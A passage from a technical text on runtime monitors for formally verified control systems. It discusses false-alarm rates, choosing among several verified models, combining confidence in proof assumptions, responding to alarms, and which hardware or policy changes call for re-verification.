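| Water tank | 94% | 93% |
| Train control | 100% | 98% |

The water tank monitor thus missed some violations and raised false alarms in about 7% of conforming steps. Even the train monitor's 2% false-alarm rate is a practical problem, because if the alarms were independent, about 64% of conforming 50-step runs would contain at least one. An operator who sees so many may be tempted to loosen the monitor, as happened in the highway study. Widening the model and repeating the proof is safer, because a passed check then still implies safety.

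### Choosing among several verified models

A system can keep several verified models and discard those that the measurements contradict, rather than stopping at the first alarm. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) applies this approach to policies that continue to learn during operation. At each step, the policy may choose only actions that are safe in all the remaining models. As the system discards models, more actions become available. One version of the algorithm prioritizes safe actions that can distinguish between the remaining models.

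A theorem guarantees that the system stays safe if at least one of the initial models is accurate. In a cruise-control simulation, an unknown factor changed the effect of the acceleration command. The factor was different in each of 1,000 training episodes but constant within an episode. The method had no crashes, whereas Justified Speculative Control, which used a single model, had 204. The set of models included the true one by design, so the result supports the theorem but does not show how often its condition holds in practice.

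The robot on the track can violate this condition. Suppose one model has it moving exactly as commanded and the other has it moving exactly 10% too far. A 2 m move is safe from positions below 8 m in the first model and below 7.8 m in the second, so the robot initially uses the 7.8 m limit. It starts at 1.84 m, and its first step is exactly as long as commanded. This rules out the second model and raises the limit to 8 m. At 7.84 m the robot therefore moves again, slips on the strip and hits the wall. Neither model included the strip, but discarding the second model removed the 7.8 m limit, which would have prevented the crash.

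If the robot overshoots by 5%, the first step refutes both models. The published algorithm permits any action that is safe in every remaining model, so when no models remain, it permits every action. An implementation has to treat an empty set of models as an alarm and switch to the fallback.

### Estimating confidence in an assumption

Some assumptions, such as a bound on the average noise of a sensor, are impossible to check in one step. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, estimate the probability that each assumption holds and combine the estimates into one figure for the whole proof. The individual monitors should be calibrated, so that an assumption holds in 90% of the cases where its monitor outputs 90%.

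If a proof needs two assumptions with probabilities of 95% and 90%, multiplying them gives a probability of about 86% that both hold. This is correct if the assumptions are independent, but otherwise the probability could be as low as 85%. The researchers also consider a weighted average, which can be far too optimistic. For probabilities of 90% and 10%, an equal-weight average gives 50%, although both assumptions can hold together at most 10% of the time. The researchers' bound on overconfidence covers the product but not the average.

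The approach was tested on an underwater vehicle and a simulated car that has to climb a hill, both with neural-network controllers. The combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and successfully predicted safety violations.

Interpreting the combined figure as the probability of safety also requires that most behaviour outside the model be unsafe. Ruchkin and colleagues state this requirement, and the robot with constant slip does not meet it. Every run violates the model, so a good monitor would report almost no confidence in the proof, but only one start in forty leads to a collision. Low confidence is therefore a reason to stop relying on the proof, but it does not measure the risk of a crash.

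### Responding to an alarm

The order of the response matters, because investigating the cause takes longer than the next control step.

1. **Fall back.** The fallback takes over at once, without waiting for anyone to find out whether the alarm is genuine. Resuming the run afterwards requires a proof that covers the current state. The robot that stopped at 3.44 m is outside the query's start set of 0 to 2 m, so it has to return there first.
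2. **Withdraw the claim.** Until the cause is known, the operator should stop citing the proof for every robot that shares the model. If an exact check of the trace shows that the log was wrong or the monitor was stricter than the model, the claim can return unchanged.
3. **Collect traces.** The log should include the raw readings, commands and time stamps from before the alarm. It usually contains only one violation, because the fallback ends the run. Further tests, with the wall removed, can show whether the cause is the command, the floor or the motor.
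4. **Refit and verify again.** The engineer enlarges the model until it contains the new traces and runs the query again. Fulton and Platzer describe updates that change a model, its control rules and its proof together, for example by adding a disturbance to the equations.
5. **Test before renewing the claim.** The evidence for the refitted model has to come from new runs.

A single genuine alarm doesn't refute a statistical claim. At a violation rate of 0.1%, a fleet that makes 10,000 runs a day should average ten alarms a day. Sixteen or more would occur on fewer than 5% of days, so a count that high suggests that the violation rate has risen.

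### Changes that require a new check without an alarm

If a monitor reports no violations after a change, that is not evidence that the old proof still applies. If someone retrains the policy, the robot's motion may still satisfy the model, but nobody has shown that the new policy is safe in that model. If the hardware or floor changes, the robot's motion may first violate the model when the robot is right in front of the wall.

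| Change | What it puts in doubt | What to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained policy | The solver's result and the tested range of states and actions | The query, closed-loop runs, and tests of new states and actions |
| Same policy on a new processor or with lower precision | Whether the motors receive π(x) on time | Comparison of outputs and delays |
| New sensor, motor, wheels or firmware | The bounds on noise and disturbance | Conformance tests, and the query if the model has to change |
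| New floor, load or temperature range | Whether the tests represent operation | Conformance tests under the new conditions, and the query if the model has to change |
| New obstacles or other agents | The unsafe set and the model of the surroundings | The query and the matching conformance tests |
| Wider start set or longer runs | The range of states and the number of steps in the query | The query and tests in newly reachable states |
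| Different time between decisions | The meaning of every transition | All of the above |
| New monitor or fallback | The values of D and H | The margin calculation and the fallback tests |

Wear is gradual, so there is no specific date on which to run a new check. The size of the residuals is more informative about wear than the alarms are. If the robot's largest daily residual rises from 0.05 to 0.08 m over a month, every step has passed, but the residual is approaching the model's limit of 0.1 m. A maintenance threshold at 0.08 m would prompt new tests while the proof still applies.
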